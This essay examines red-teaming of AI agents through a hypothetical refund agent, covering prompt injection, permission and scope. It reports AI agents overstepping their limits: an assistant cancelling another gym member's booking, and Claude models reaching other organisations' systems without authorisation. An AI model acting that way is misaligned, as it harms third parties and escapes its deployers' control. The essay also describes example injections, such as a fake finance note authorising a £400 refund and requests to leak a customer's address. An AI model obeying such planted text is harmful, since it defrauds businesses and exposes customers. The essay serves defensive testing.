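# Red-Teaming Your Own AI Agent and Attacking Someone Else's: Permission, Scope and the Line Between Them

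## AI agents, red-teaming and the same attack in two settings

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses so that they can be fixed. The name comes from war games, in which a red team plays the enemy and a blue team defends. Computer security adopted the practice first and AI developers more recently, according to *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, a summary of guidance from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Companies now red-team AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them take actions over several steps as well as produce text. A company that tests its own agent sends it the same hostile messages that a fraudster would send. If someone sends those messages to another company's agent without permission, real people can lose money or privacy.

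### What an agent consists of

Accounts of an agent's parts differ slightly. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists a model, tools and instructions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) groups the instructions and guardrails as the "harness" and adds the environment the agent runs in. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), notes that some agents also have memory.

The model is a language model. The instructions are text that the deployer (the organisation that puts the agent into use) places before everything else the model reads. Tools are functions the surrounding software can run, such as a database search or a payment. Memory consists of stored notes from earlier work, which the software can feed back to the model.

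These parts work in a loop. The software sends the model its instructions and a task. The model's output names a tool and the inputs for it, and the software runs the tool and sends the result back to the model as new text. The loop usually ends when the model replies without calling a tool. OpenAI does not count simple chatbots as agents, because their models do not control a workflow.

A hypothetical retailer sells household goods online. It pays an outside company for the use of a model and connects that model to a mailbox, an order database, a payment company's refund function and a message channel to a courier firm. The courier firm has its own agent, which answers queries about parcels. A customer writes that a £40 kettle arrived broken. Without any employee's involvement, the retailer's agent reads the email, looks up the order, asks the courier's agent whether the driver recorded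 any damage, compares the answer with the refund policy in its instructions, sends £40 back to the customer's card and writes a polite reply.

The example is only a little ahead of common practice. OpenAI's guide gives refund approval as a typical job for an agent. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* that most companies still want a human to approve high-impact actions, though the major customer-service platforms already let agents settle routine requests alone.

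### How hostile text turns into actions

The weakness that attackers use most is in how a model receives its input. NIST explains that data and instructions do not reach a language model through separate channels. The retailer's refund policy, the customer's email and the courier's answer all arrive as text, and the model may treat a sentence in the email as an instruction. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text where an agent will read it, to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions.

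NIST calls an injection direct if it comes from the system's main user, and indirect if a third party hides it in something the system will read, such as a web page or a document. An injection in a customer's email to the refund agent could be classed as either. The customer is in one sense the agent's user, but the agent works for the retailer, and to the retailer the email is outside material that the agent has to process. An injection hidden in the courier's tracking notes would be more clearly indirect.

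A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. Injections often use jailbreak techniques, but an attacker can also use them to get something ordinary. For example, an attacker might get a refund agent, which isn't trained to refuse refunds in general, to issue one that the retailer never approved.

*When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026), by ZwillGen, a law firm that tests agents for clients, contrasts attacks on chatbots with attacks on agents. A successful attack on a chatbot usually produces text or an image. The text may do harm, but somebody still has to act on it, whereas an agent can act on its own output. In an Australian case that ZwillGen describes, a gym member asked an AI assistant for a place in a class. Although nobody had attacked the assistant, it cancelled another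 member's hold, which moved its own user up the waiting list.

A refusal also doesn't always mean that the agent took no harmful action. Chen and colleagues saw some agents carry out a harmful action and then refuse it in their closing message. They suspect this happened because the software had the model call several tools in one batch, without weighing the effect of each.

The same researchers measured how often attacks on customer-service agents worked. Their agents could issue refunds and store credit, change orders and email customers, all on simulated systems. When a supposed customer just asked for a fraudulent refund or credit, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) was at most 25% for all eight combinations of model and agent software. The researchers then pursued the same goals with more elaborate attacks, which could include jailbreak techniques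 and text planted in the agent's tools. These attacks succeeded 95% of the time against three combinations, all running OpenAI models, but never against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the company's own Claude Code software. The 95% figure probably overstates how easily an attacker would succeed, because the researchers had selected attacks that already worked on a stand-in agent, for instance one running an earlier OpenAI model, and such attacks are likely to work on related models too.

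A public competition produced much lower figures. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to trigger a specified harmful action and leave no trace of it in the agent's final message to its user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for the most resistant to 8.5% for the least. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. An outsider emailing a shop would have neither advantage. But emails are free to send, and if each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, 200 emails would give an attacker about a 63% chance of at least one success. Newer models have been released since both studies, so the percentages describe models from early 2026 and before. They are still high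 enough to explain why a deployer would want to attack its own agent before somebody else does.

### Names for the tests, and for the places where they run

Security professionals have long done this kind of work, which they call penetration testing. One definition in NIST's *penetration testing* entry describes testers who mimic real attacks to get around a system's security features. These tests often involve real attacks on real systems and data, with the same tools that attackers use. An observer therefore can't tell a tester from an intruder by the tools or the realism of the attack.

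The phrase "red team" looks more promising, at least in its older sense, which includes permission. NIST's *red team* entry, which comes from a US government security glossary, describes people "authorized and organized" to imitate an adversary. NIST's definition for AI doesn't require authorization. It describes red teaming as a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often by adversarial methods. Someone who methodically attacks a stranger's agent would meet the AI definition but not the security one. I suspect this causes a good deal of confusion, since people in the two fields use the same term with different conditions in mind.

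Tests before release usually take place in a staging environment, a copy of the system with invented data and simulated counterparties. Such a copy can still contain live connections, and testers need to know where they are. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea built staging environments to study how agents handle private data, as described in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). For most tools, including the database and email that their refund-support agent used, they ran imitation servers on their own machines and kept them off the internet, so that an agent could do nothing irreversible. They made an exception for Slack, a workplace chat service that is hard to imitate. In some tasks other than refund support, agents posted to a real Slack workspace, where actual users could see the messages.

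A sandbox is an isolated computer environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. Staging copies often run in sandboxes. Isolation can fail, and Anthropic has reported four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the player must retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", from a mock system. Developers use these exercises to test how well their agents can hack. The agent attacks the mock system, which reverses its role in the refund example.

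### One email, sent twice

Suppose a tester on the retailer's staff writes a hostile email that opens as a complaint about a missing parcel. Further down, the tester adds a paragraph that looks like a note from the finance department, stating that the company has already approved a £400 refund on a £40 order. The tester also asks for the address on another customer's order and asks the agent to tell the courier that the parcel is lost. None of this takes technical skill. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) contains a similar test, a support ticket in which a customer comments that a staff member already agreed to a full refund and a discount.

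The tester first sends the email to the staging copy, and the attack works. The agent looks up a fictitious order and calls the refund function, and a program that imitates the payment company records a £400 refund. The agent replies with a fictitious address. Its message to the courier goes to a short script that returns "noted". The tester reads the log, reports the fault to the engineers and resets the copy. Chen and colleagues built more than 50 simulated services because a tool call on a live system can do irreversible harm, whereas they could undo everything that happened in the simulations.

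Then the tester sends the same email to a rival retailer whose live refund agent uses the same model and similar tools. It works again. This time, a real person's address arrives in the tester's inbox. The payment company pays out £400 and has little reason to question the request, which comes from the rival's own system with valid credentials. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a red-teaming study of Google's protocol for payments by agents, argues that cryptographic safeguards protect the execution of a payment but not the agent's reasoning behind it. The courier's agent receives a false report about a parcel and may open a claim. If the email kept the refund agent's summary looking normal, the rival may not notice anything until someone checks the accounts.

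The text is identical, and so is the agent's mistake. What differs is the following.

| | The retailer's staging copy | The rival's live agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The retailer asked for the attack | Nobody at the rival agreed to it |
| Who bears the loss | Nobody, since the money is simulated | The rival, and possibly the payment company or the courier |
| Whose data the attack exposes | Invented customers' | A real customer's |
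| Who can stop it | The tester, at any moment | The rival, if it notices |
| Who receives the finding | Engineers who can fix the fault | The tester, who may or may not pass it on |

The five rows of this table can change separately. Here they all change together, so the usual summary, that one agent is yours and the other is not, works. If the tester sends the email to the retailer's own live agent, the retailer's permission still stands, but a real customer's address leaks and the courier firm, which agreed to nothing, gets a false report. If the rival hires the tester to attack its agent, the agent still belongs to the rival, but the objection to the attack largely disappears. An independent researcher might also buy a kettle from the rival, aim the attack only at that order, return the money and report the flaw the same day. That researcher has no permission, but does little damage and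 gets the finding to the people who can use it.

Ownership is also not clear-cut for the retailer's "own" agent, because outsiders control several of its parts. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes deployers from tool providers, third parties such as merchants, and users. The retailer does not own the model, the payment service or the courier's agent.

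Which of the five differences makes the first email a test and the second an intrusion, and is any one of them enough by itself? If permission decides it, ownership matters mainly because it helps show who can give permission. But if the deciding factor is harm to people who never agreed to take part, a company's attack on an agent it calls its own can also be an intrusion.

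## Permission: who can authorise an attack on an agent and its parts

If permission separates a test from an intrusion, a tester needs to know what counts as permission. Authorisation for an attack has to meet four conditions:

- The person who gives it has authority over the target.
- It covers the act that the tester actually carries out.
- It exists before the act.
- The person who gave it can withdraw it.

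Suppose the retailer's head of customer service is in charge of the refund agent. On Monday she tells a tester to send hostile emails to the staging copy. Her permission doesn't cover the live agent or the emails the tester sent on Sunday out of curiosity. If she phones on Thursday to call the test off, Friday's emails are unauthorised even if they are identical to Wednesday's. The fourth condition, which is easy to overlook, means that she must be able to reach the tester and the tester must be able to stop the attack. This takes some planning when software is sending the emails.

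### What people mistake for permission

Ownership is usually good evidence of authority, but it is neither sufficient nor necessary. A landlord can't invite a locksmith to practise on a rented flat's door while the tenant is away. A hosting company may let a retailer that rents its servers attack the programs the retailer runs on them.

Ordinary access is even weaker evidence of permission. The rival shop publishes an email address so that customers can complain, and anyone may write to it, but that doesn't give them permission to attack the agent behind the address. Nor does paying for an account give a customer permission to attack the service. Under the May 2025 version of its services agreement, since replaced, OpenAI gave customers "only a limited right to use the Services" and forbade them to bypass its safety measures.

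Good intentions affect how people, and sometimes the law, judge a tester afterwards, but they don't create permission. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit "unsolicited safety testing", a phrase that describes the work of well-meaning researchers far better than that of thieves. The rival's manager may be grateful for a report of the flaw and decide not to complain about the attack, but the tester still had no permission when sending the email.

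### The Dallas County courthouse

Even professionals with a signed contract can fail to meet the first condition. In 2019 Iowa's state court administration hired the security company Coalfire Labs to test the state courts' buildings and computer systems. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020), the terms allowed Coalfire's testers to impersonate staff, follow employees through doors and enter restricted areas, but not to force doors open or tamper with alarms.

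After midnight on 11 September, Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn found a door of the Dallas County courthouse unlocked. They closed it, let it lock, and opened it again by working a plastic cutting board through the crack. An alarm went off, and they waited for the police. The deputies who came read the men's authorisation letter, phoned some of the court officials listed on it and seemed satisfied.

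Then the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived and the two men went to jail. They spent nearly 24 hours there on a felony burglary charge, with bail set at $100,000. Prosecutors later reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020.

Some of Sheriff Leonard's objections concerned what the contract covered. He considered the men's use of a cutting board a way of forcing a door, and he accused them of trying to switch off the alarm, which Coalfire denied. One official listed on the letter also told the deputies he didn't believe the men had permission for physical break-ins. But better wording could not have resolved another of Leonard's objections, that the building belonged to the county's taxpayers and the state "had no authority to authorize a break-in". He wrote this in an email that Coalfire quoted, as reported in TechSpot's *Iowa hired a cybersecurity firm to do penetration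 testing*.

The state's courts hired a law firm to investigate, but it did not settle whether he was right. According to the Associated Press (2019), the firm found that the state seemed to have authority over security in the parts of a county courthouse that it oversees, but it was unclear whether this authority extended beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers. The firm also found the contract ambiguous about entry outside business hours. It found no deception by either side. In its view, the biggest failure was that nobody had considered the counties, which provide security for their own courthouses. The contract had come from the courts' information technology staff.

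The same two men had tested the state's Judicial Branch Building, home of the Iowa Supreme Court, under the same engagement. According to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), a state trooper came across them there, verified their authorisation and let them carry on, although the Associated Press had reported that nobody detected them. Their contact found their business card on his desk in the morning and emailed his congratulations. But apparently identical permission led to jail when they tested a building that a county guarded.

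Dallas County agreed in January 2026 to settle the testers' lawsuit, for $600,000 according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026). De Mercurio and Wynn take the settlement as confirmation that their work was authorised. It is good evidence that the county expected trouble defending the arrests, but it doesn't show whether the state could permit the entry, because an arrest can be wrongful even when the permission behind the act was defective. Here, the two men had waited for the police and handed over a letter from the state's courts, so they were unlikely to be burglars, whoever owned the building. Leonard still maintained that what they did was illegal.

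Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that the company hadn't known what the state owned and what the county owned. He raised the same problem for computers. Coalfire would typically treat a request from a client's head of security to test certain internet addresses as sufficient, but after the arrests he was asking when a lawyer should check such requests. Iowa's chief justice went further for the courts, requiring legal review of every testing contract and consultation with sheriffs, and banning break-ins and after-hours entry.

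### The refund agent, part by part

At least half a dozen organisations, most of them private companies, have a claim to the retailer's refund agent, compared with two public bodies for the courthouse.

The model belongs to its provider, which has its own rules on attacks. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits intentionally bypassing its products' guardrails, for example through "jailbreaking or prompt injection", "without prior authorization from Anthropic". The company applies this to anyone who submits inputs, including the end users of other firms' products built on Claude. On Anthropic's terms, a tester who emails an unauthorised attack to a rival's Claude-based agent breaks the rule even if they have never opened an account. This does not settle whether the tester is legally bound by a policy they never accepted.

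OpenAI prohibits "circumventing our safeguards" but can grant exceptions case by case, each limited to the approved partner, use and conditions. Google's terms of service, as reproduced by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, prohibit jailbreaking and prompt injection "except as part of our safety and bug testing programs".

Read literally, some of these rules would stop the retailer from testing its own agent for prompt injection, which is one of the first things it should test. The providers probably don't intend that. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers red-team their applications, and suggests checking whether an injected instruction can redirect them. This advice is consistent with the rules if permission depends on whose rules the attack tries to defeat. The email that claims a £400 refund attacks the retailer's refund policy. A prompt that uses the refund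 agent to extract instructions for a weapon attacks OpenAI's safeguards, so the retailer needs OpenAI's consent. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* supports this reading a little, since its example of getting round safety filters is "manipulating the model to contravene our policies", meaning Google's.

The distinction is hard to apply, especially to Anthropic's wording. Providers train their models to resist planted instructions, so a successful injection has arguably bypassed the provider's safeguard as well as the retailer's policy. Anthropic's clause on jailbreaking mentions "harmful output", which hardly describes a fake refund in a staging copy, but it also names prompt injection. Anthropic allows security testing on systems that the tester owns or operates, but that exception applies to its rules on breaking into computers and networks, and the jailbreaking clause is among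 its rules on platform abuse. A retailer that uses Claude would be wise to ask for written permission.

Permission to attack a model may even depend on who sells access to it. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its cloud and tells customers that they should also red-team the base model to find gaps in the existing safety systems. This advice is much closer to an invitation than anything in OpenAI's usage policies, but it appears in a manual, so a cautious retailer would still read its contract.

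Cloud hosts have clearer rules. Amazon's hosting business, AWS, used to treat customers' penetration tests as a breach of its terms unless they followed a set procedure. In an old blog post, AWS explained that such tests are "often indistinguishable from real attacks", and that the procedure kept its staff from responding to them as attacks. In Iowa, nobody had given the local police a similar warning, as the client didn't want them told in advance. AWS customers may now test their own infrastructure "without prior approval for listed services", according to the company's *Vulnerability Reporting*.

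This freedom covers only the customer's own account. AWS doesn't let customers test the underlying AWS services. It also asks them to submit a request form before a "red team" exercise or a capture-the-flag event, though not before a penetration test. People use "red team exercise" and "penetration test" for much the same work, so whether the retailer needs approval might depend on what it calls its test. Similarly, under Google's *Cloud Security FAQ*, customers needn't give notice of a penetration test as long as it affects only their own projects.

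A retailer that builds on a ready-made service has less freedom to test. For example, a shop might well handle refund queries with Connect Customer, AWS's contact-centre product. AWS's *Load and penetration / security testing policies for Connect Customer* prohibits customers from running penetration tests on the product because of the risk of damage. Customers may run load tests, which check how a system copes with heavy traffic, but only at night and with AWS's approval at least two weeks ahead. They must also name an emergency contact whom AWS can reach during the test, which in practice lets AWS withdraw its approval. AWS can't consent on anyone else's behalf, and even with its approval the customer is responsible for any damage to AWS, its other customers or outsiders.

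The retailer can readily authorise attacks on its own code and instructions, because it wrote them and runs them. Much of the code around them will be open-source software by other people, but attacking the retailer's copy doesn't affect anyone else's. The testing tool can add its own restrictions. OpenAI's *Red teaming*, the documentation for a testing service sold to companies, limits customers to material that they own or have express authorisation to test. It also forbids them to use the service to look for flaws in open-source or other third-party code without OpenAI's written permission. The retailer could therefore be entitled to attack its copy of a library but have to use a different tool.

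The retailer only has an account with the payment company. It can order a refund of £40, and presumably it can also choose to waste £360 of its own money on a live test, but it can't authorise anyone to break into the payment company's servers or deceive its fraud checks. Anthropic's separate guidance for agents, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, prohibits unauthorised or fraudulent payment processing, though it's debatable whether that covers a deliberately wrong refund from the retailer's own account. Similarly, the retailer may read and send mail from its mailbox, but only the email company can permit an attack on the mail system.

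Only the courier firm can permit an attack on its agent. Its arrangement with the retailer covers questions about parcels, not false reports that a parcel is lost. The courier's agent also has its own model and host, so the courier might agree to an injection test and then find that it needs consent from a model provider with which the retailer has no dealings. A tester has more parties to check with for an agent than for a building. Chris Nickerson, a security consultant whom KrebsOnSecurity interviewed about the Iowa arrests, complained that newcomers to the trade have no standard for checking whether the city, the state and the building's owner are all "in lock step".

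Finally, the retailer can let its order staff look up customers' addresses, but it can't agree on a customer's behalf to an attack that emails their address to a stranger. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit distributing people's private information "without their authorization", so the customer is the one to ask. A tester who buys a kettle can consent to an attack on that order, but no customer can consent for everyone else in the database.

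| Part | Who can permit an attack on it | What the retailer may do without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model's provider | Test its own refund rules, if it uses OpenAI; the position is less clear with Anthropic |
| Hosting | The cloud host | Test its own systems, within limits, on AWS or Google; run no penetration tests on Connect Customer |
| Code and instructions | The retailer | Run any test that its testing tool's terms allow |
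| Mailbox and other rented tools | The company that runs each one | Use them normally |
| Payment service | The payment company | Order genuine refunds, and probably risk its own money |
| Courier's agent | The courier firm, subject to its suppliers' terms | Ask about parcels |
| Customers' data | Each customer, for their own data | Use invented records |

The retailer owns its agent and can switch it off, rename it or rewrite its refund policy, but it can't authorise every attack on the agent because other parties control many of its parts. Testing a staging copy avoids most of this problem, but the copy normally still sends its text to the provider's real model, where the provider's terms apply.

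A retailer that tests its agent without asking the model provider first could lose access to the model. Anthropic monitors use of its models and may throttle or suspend a customer it suspects of breaking its policy. If the staging copy and the live agent share an account, a week of heavy testing could take the shop's refund desk offline. Opening a second account to avoid detection would break another rule. OpenAI recommends that developers label each end user's requests with an identifier, which helps it act against one person's misuse without disrupting the whole organisation. A retailer could give its testers their own identifier, which would help OpenAI trace the unusual traffic but wouldn't amount to permission.

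### Whether a deployer may test everything it answers for

This arrangement is somewhat backwards. Anthropic makes deployers responsible for what their agents do, including through tools and connected systems. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement made customers responsible for all activity under their accounts. They also had to cover OpenAI's costs if an outsider brought a claim over their application, while OpenAI supplied the service largely "as is". So the retailer answers for the £400 refund, but its right to test is most doubtful for the component that an injection is meant to fool, which a fraudster will attack without asking the provider for permission. De Mercurio and Wynn make a similar complaint about Iowa, saying that restrictions introduced after their arrest create "blind spots".

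The objection fails as a claim about authority. A restaurant is responsible for the food it serves, but it still can't inspect a supplier's farm without permission. Its responsibility gives it a strong reason to demand evidence from the supplier or buy elsewhere. The retailer is in the same position with its courier, which has its own customers and obligations and never agreed to bear the burden of the retailer's checks.

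The objection is much stronger as a complaint about the providers' terms. The retailer can ask for an exception, but OpenAI decides on these case by case, and a kettle retailer has little bargaining power. There is also no good substitute for the provider's consent. OpenAI's 2025 agreement entitled customers to request its latest security audit once a year, but an audit of OpenAI's own controls won't show whether the refund agent would act on a fake note from the finance department. The retailer could test a different model that it is free to attack, but the results would be weak evidence about the one it uses, because resistance to attack varied widely among the agents that Chen and colleagues tested.

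Cloud hosts handle this better. They give every customer standing permission to test within its own account and ask for a report of any flaw that turns out to be the host's. AWS, for example, asks customers to contact it immediately if they find a flaw in one of its services. Model providers have a reason for caution that hosts mostly lack. A test on one customer's servers can stay on those servers, whereas a jailbreak that one customer discovers may work against every other customer of the same model. Providers should deal with that risk by controlling what testers do with a jailbreak once they have it, rather than by leaving deployers unsure whether they may look for injections in their own products, especially since OpenAI already advises deployers to do so.

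Needing permission from the payment company, the courier and the customers restricts the retailer less, because it can simulate them in most of its tests. If a script that replies "noted" stands in for the courier's agent, the retailer can still see whether its refund agent will send the courier a false report, which is the behaviour the retailer is responsible for. The script can't show what the courier's real agent would do with the report, such as opening a claim or sending back an answer that misleads the refund agent further. To test that, the retailer needs the courier's permission.

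## Scope: what a test may touch, and the arguments for limiting it

Even a tester who has everyone's permission needs to know what that permission covers. The scope of a test defines which systems, methods, data and times it may involve. Testers and their clients record the scope in a document called the rules of engagement, along with whom to contact, when to stop and how to handle findings.

### What goes into the rules

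The usual model for such a document predates AI agents. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) recommends a written plan for every test. The plan should state what the test covers, who may carry it out, how it will run, how testers should treat sensitive data, and what happens if something goes wrong. Rules of engagement contain the same information and also permit acts that the organisation normally forbids, such as breaking into its computers.

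Much of the guide's template covers things that people forget. Scarfone and colleagues want the document to name the systems that testers may attack and those they must leave alone, such as a payroll database too important to risk. It should describe forbidden acts with wording that "leaves no room for interpretation", and state when testing must stop and who can restart it. Testers should list the IP addresses of their own computers so that the client's staff can recognise their traffic. If part of the system sits on another company's network, that company usually has to agree in writing. The template also includes a signed form for testers to show to the police, though De Mercurio and Wynn went to jail in Iowa despite having a similar letter.

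Newer AI guidance keeps much of this structure. The *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)* has testers define their scenarios and set up isolated environments before they attack. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) has red teams confirm beforehand how they will escalate a problem.

But a list of network addresses doesn't describe the scope of an agent test very well. When the refund agent tells the courier that a parcel is lost, the agent connects to the courier's computers through a channel it uses all day, while the tester never connects to them. In one of the tests in the CSA guide, testers use a compromised agent's credentials to try to get into the systems linked to it, to see how far the damage could spread. The rules for an agent test therefore have to limit what both the tester and the target can reach.

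For the refund agent's staging copy, short rules of engagement might look like this:

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether a customer's email can make the agent pay, disclose or report something against the retailer's policy |
| Targets | The staging copy, version 14: its instructions, order database, mailbox and refund function |
| Simulated parts | The payment company and the courier's agent. The courier script answers "noted", gives a mistaken report or sends a hostile reply |
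| Exclusions | The live refund agent and its mailbox; the real payment company; the courier's real agent; the model provider's servers, except for ordinary requests to the model; anything not listed as a target |
| Methods | Hostile emails and planted text, including prompt injection, up to 2,000 emails. No attempts to get content that the provider trained its model to refuse |
| Accounts and data | A test account that the model provider has approved in writing; 500 invented customers with addresses at example.com |
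| Time | 11 to 15 January 2027, 9 am to 5 pm |
| Contacts | The head of customer service, who can end the test at any time; the engineer on call; a deputy for each |
| Stop conditions | Anything other than a request to the model leaves the staging network; a real person's data appears; the model provider objects. Only the head of customer service can restart the test |
| Findings | Report each working attack to the engineers the same day and any flaw in the model to its provider; encrypt the logs and delete them 90 days after the repair |
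| Signatures | The head of customer service and the leader of the test team |

The invented customers have addresses at example.com, a domain nobody can register, because mail to an invented address at a popular email service might reach a real person. The first stop condition makes an exception for the model because the staging copy still uses the provider's real model. Without the exception, the test would have to end at the first email.

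### Before release and after it

A narrow scope restricts a test very little before release, because the staging copy has no real customers or money to exclude. Scarfone and colleagues suggest testing duplicates of live systems as one way to reduce risk, but warn that even experienced penetration testers can't eliminate the risk of damage.

Once the agent is live, a test with the same exclusions may miss the attack that matters, because a fraudster would go through the live mailbox, the real refund function and perhaps the courier's agent. But including those systems affects people who have nothing to do with the test. The tester's emails wait in the same queue as customers' complaints. If the agent keeps notes between conversations, a planted sentence about approved refunds could affect another customer's case a week later. Engineers also can't restore a live order database to an earlier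 state without losing the real orders placed since then.

A live test can still keep the harm small. Staff can place the orders that the tester attacks, and the tester can work at a quiet hour with someone from customer service on the phone. Scarfone and colleagues note that a test can stop at the point where the next step would do damage. Here, the agent could be allowed to request the £400 refund while engineers record the request and block the payment. That would reveal the flaw without moving any money.

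### Consent, and attackers who don't ask for it

Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, place consent, harm prevention and accountability among the long-standing ethical concerns of penetration testing. Each of them supports an argument for limiting scope. The argument from consent is the simplest:

1. People who bear the risk of a test should have agreed to it.
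2. A live attack on the refund agent puts customers, the payment company and the courier at risk.
3. Of all these parties, only the retailer has agreed.
4. So the retailer's test should leave out whatever would put the others at risk.

The first premise is too strong. The retailer exposes its customers to some risk whenever it updates the agent's software, and nobody expects it to ask them first. The argument needs only the weaker premise that nobody should deliberately expose other people to a serious risk to run a test if they can avoid it. The retailer can usually avoid it by testing on its staging copy.

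One objection to limiting scope is that real attackers ignore it. Scarfone and colleagues concede that organisations tend to avoid disruptive tests and to run short of time, whereas attackers take as long as they need and use any technique they like. A fraudster will attack the courier whether or not the courier has agreed to a test. Customers whom the rule protects from a test they didn't consent to may later lose money, also without their consent, to a fraud that a wider test would have caught.

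This is a good reason to make the tester's methods realistic. The retailer can let the tester lie, impersonate the finance department and spend a week on a single email, all inside the staging copy. But the same argument doesn't justify treating the courier or the customers as if they had agreed to the test, because the retailer can't consent on their behalf.

The objection is still partly right, because a limited test limits what a clean result can show. If no attack gets through, the retailer has learned only how one copy of the agent handled certain emails during one week in January. It shouldn't tell customers that the agent is safe from fraudsters. Some people also argue that the public interest can outweigh a lack of consent, but that is a case for testing without permission, and it needs more support than the fact that criminals don't ask.

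### Harm, and the flaws between systems

A tester shouldn't set off effects that they can neither foresee nor undo. The tester can foresee most effects within the staging copy and undo the rest. Outside it, the tester doesn't know whether the courier's agent will file a false report of a lost parcel, open an insurance claim or suspend a driver, and couldn't reverse any of these. The test should therefore stay within the systems that the tester and the client control.

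Happe and colleagues give a reason to think the problem is worse when an AI agent carries out the test. A traditional scanning tool does much the same thing on every run. An agent works out its own steps towards a goal, so the person who starts it can't list in advance what it will do. Hostile text on a website it is testing could even redirect it to attack another.

However, a narrow scope can hide flaws that exist only where two systems connect. Scarfone and colleagues point out that reviewing an application's source code can't detect security defects in the interfaces between components. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) calls for testing whole workflows and the dependencies between agents, as well as each model alone.

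Suppose a customer writes that the courier has already admitted losing a parcel. The refund agent copies the sentence into its question to the courier's agent, which replies, "Loss admitted, refund in full." The refund agent treats this as independent confirmation and pays, although the courier's agent has only repeated what the customer wrote. Both companies could lose money this way even after passing their own tests. The retailer won't find the flaw if it replaces the courier's agent with a script that always answers "noted", and the courier won't find it if its simulated retailer asks only sensible questions.

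Testing tools can narrow the scope further without anyone intending it. According to Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent* documentation, the automated testing service doesn't support tool calls to connected agents. A retailer that relied on it alone would leave the link to the courier untested.

The retailer and the courier can solve this with a joint test, in which they connect their two staging copies and both sign the rules. This keeps the effects away from anyone who hasn't agreed. The objection therefore succeeds against a boundary that one company draws around its own systems, but not against limits in general. A joint test still has limits, though they are wider and both companies must agree to them.

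The courier may refuse, and a kettle retailer has little influence over it. The next best option is a script that stands in for the courier and sends mistaken and hostile replies, as in the sample rules. The script can only reveal failures caused by replies that somebody thought to include, so the objection still partly holds whenever a partner won't take part.

### Accountability, and owners who hide behind scope

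The retailer's security staff have to respond to intrusions, and they can tell a test from an intrusion only if somebody recorded beforehand where the test would come from, when it would run and what it could involve. They can treat anything outside that record as an attack. So a test needs a written scope, and the testers need to stay within it.

The argument holds even for covert tests, which staff aren't supposed to know about. Scarfone and colleagues describe a trusted third party who knows about the test and checks whether suspicious activity is part of it before anyone responds. The rules should also specify whether the testers stop if a real intruder appears during the test.

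The document that protects the tester also lets the owner limit what the tester can find. Suppose the retailer suspects its agent of giving out customers' addresses. It could exclude address lookups as "too sensitive", hire a reputable security firm and truthfully announce that the firm had tested the agent. A tester who looked up an address anyway and found the leak would have broken the rules of engagement.

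This is probably the most serious of the four objections, because in a written scope an exclusion that protects the owner's reputation looks much like one that protects a third party. But accountability requires only that somebody fix the scope in advance and write it down, and the owner doesn't need to have the final say. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) gives the authorities the final say for certain financial firms. Under the article reproduced in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*, a firm assesses which of its critical functions an advanced penetration test needs to cover, and the authorities must validate the result. The firm has to identify the systems behind those functions even where it has outsourced them.

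No regulator will check which parts of its agent a kettle shop excludes from a test. The shop could publish the exclusions with the result, so that a reader who saw that address lookups were excluded would know to ask about them. Any exclusion from a test on a staging copy before release is also somewhat suspicious, because the copy has no real customers to protect and the shop has few other good reasons to exclude part of its own agent. The objection still holds where the owner alone sets the scope and nobody else sees it.

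### Measurement, and the problem of realism

The last argument, which has less to do with ethics, is that a test result helps engineers only if they know what system produced it. A change to the refund agent's model, instructions, tools or stored notes may change the result. Limiting the test to a copy in a known state keeps these fixed, so the engineers can repeat the attack, repair the agent and check the repair. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026), an announcement of two open-source tools for agent developers, also describes the need, after a failure, to replicate the incident and verify the fix.

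Testers need to repeat each attack because a model may respond differently to the same email each time. If an injection works 5% of the time and attempts are independent, 20 attempts have a 36% chance of missing it (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The tester needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. To check a repair, the tester needs about 300 failed attempts in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. A program can run that many in staging in an afternoon. If the tester sent 300 such emails to the unrepaired live agent, the agent would pay out about £6,000, at £400 for each success.

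An outsider who attacks the rival's agent usually lacks this knowledge. If the agent refuses the refund, the outsider can't tell whether the model resisted, a filter caught the email or a clerk stepped in. But the argument is weaker for attacks that succeed. If the rival's agent emails a stranger's address to the tester, it has a flaw, whatever version of the model it runs. The measurement argument is a reason to use known systems for estimating rates and checking repairs, but it does little to show that a single outside finding is worthless.

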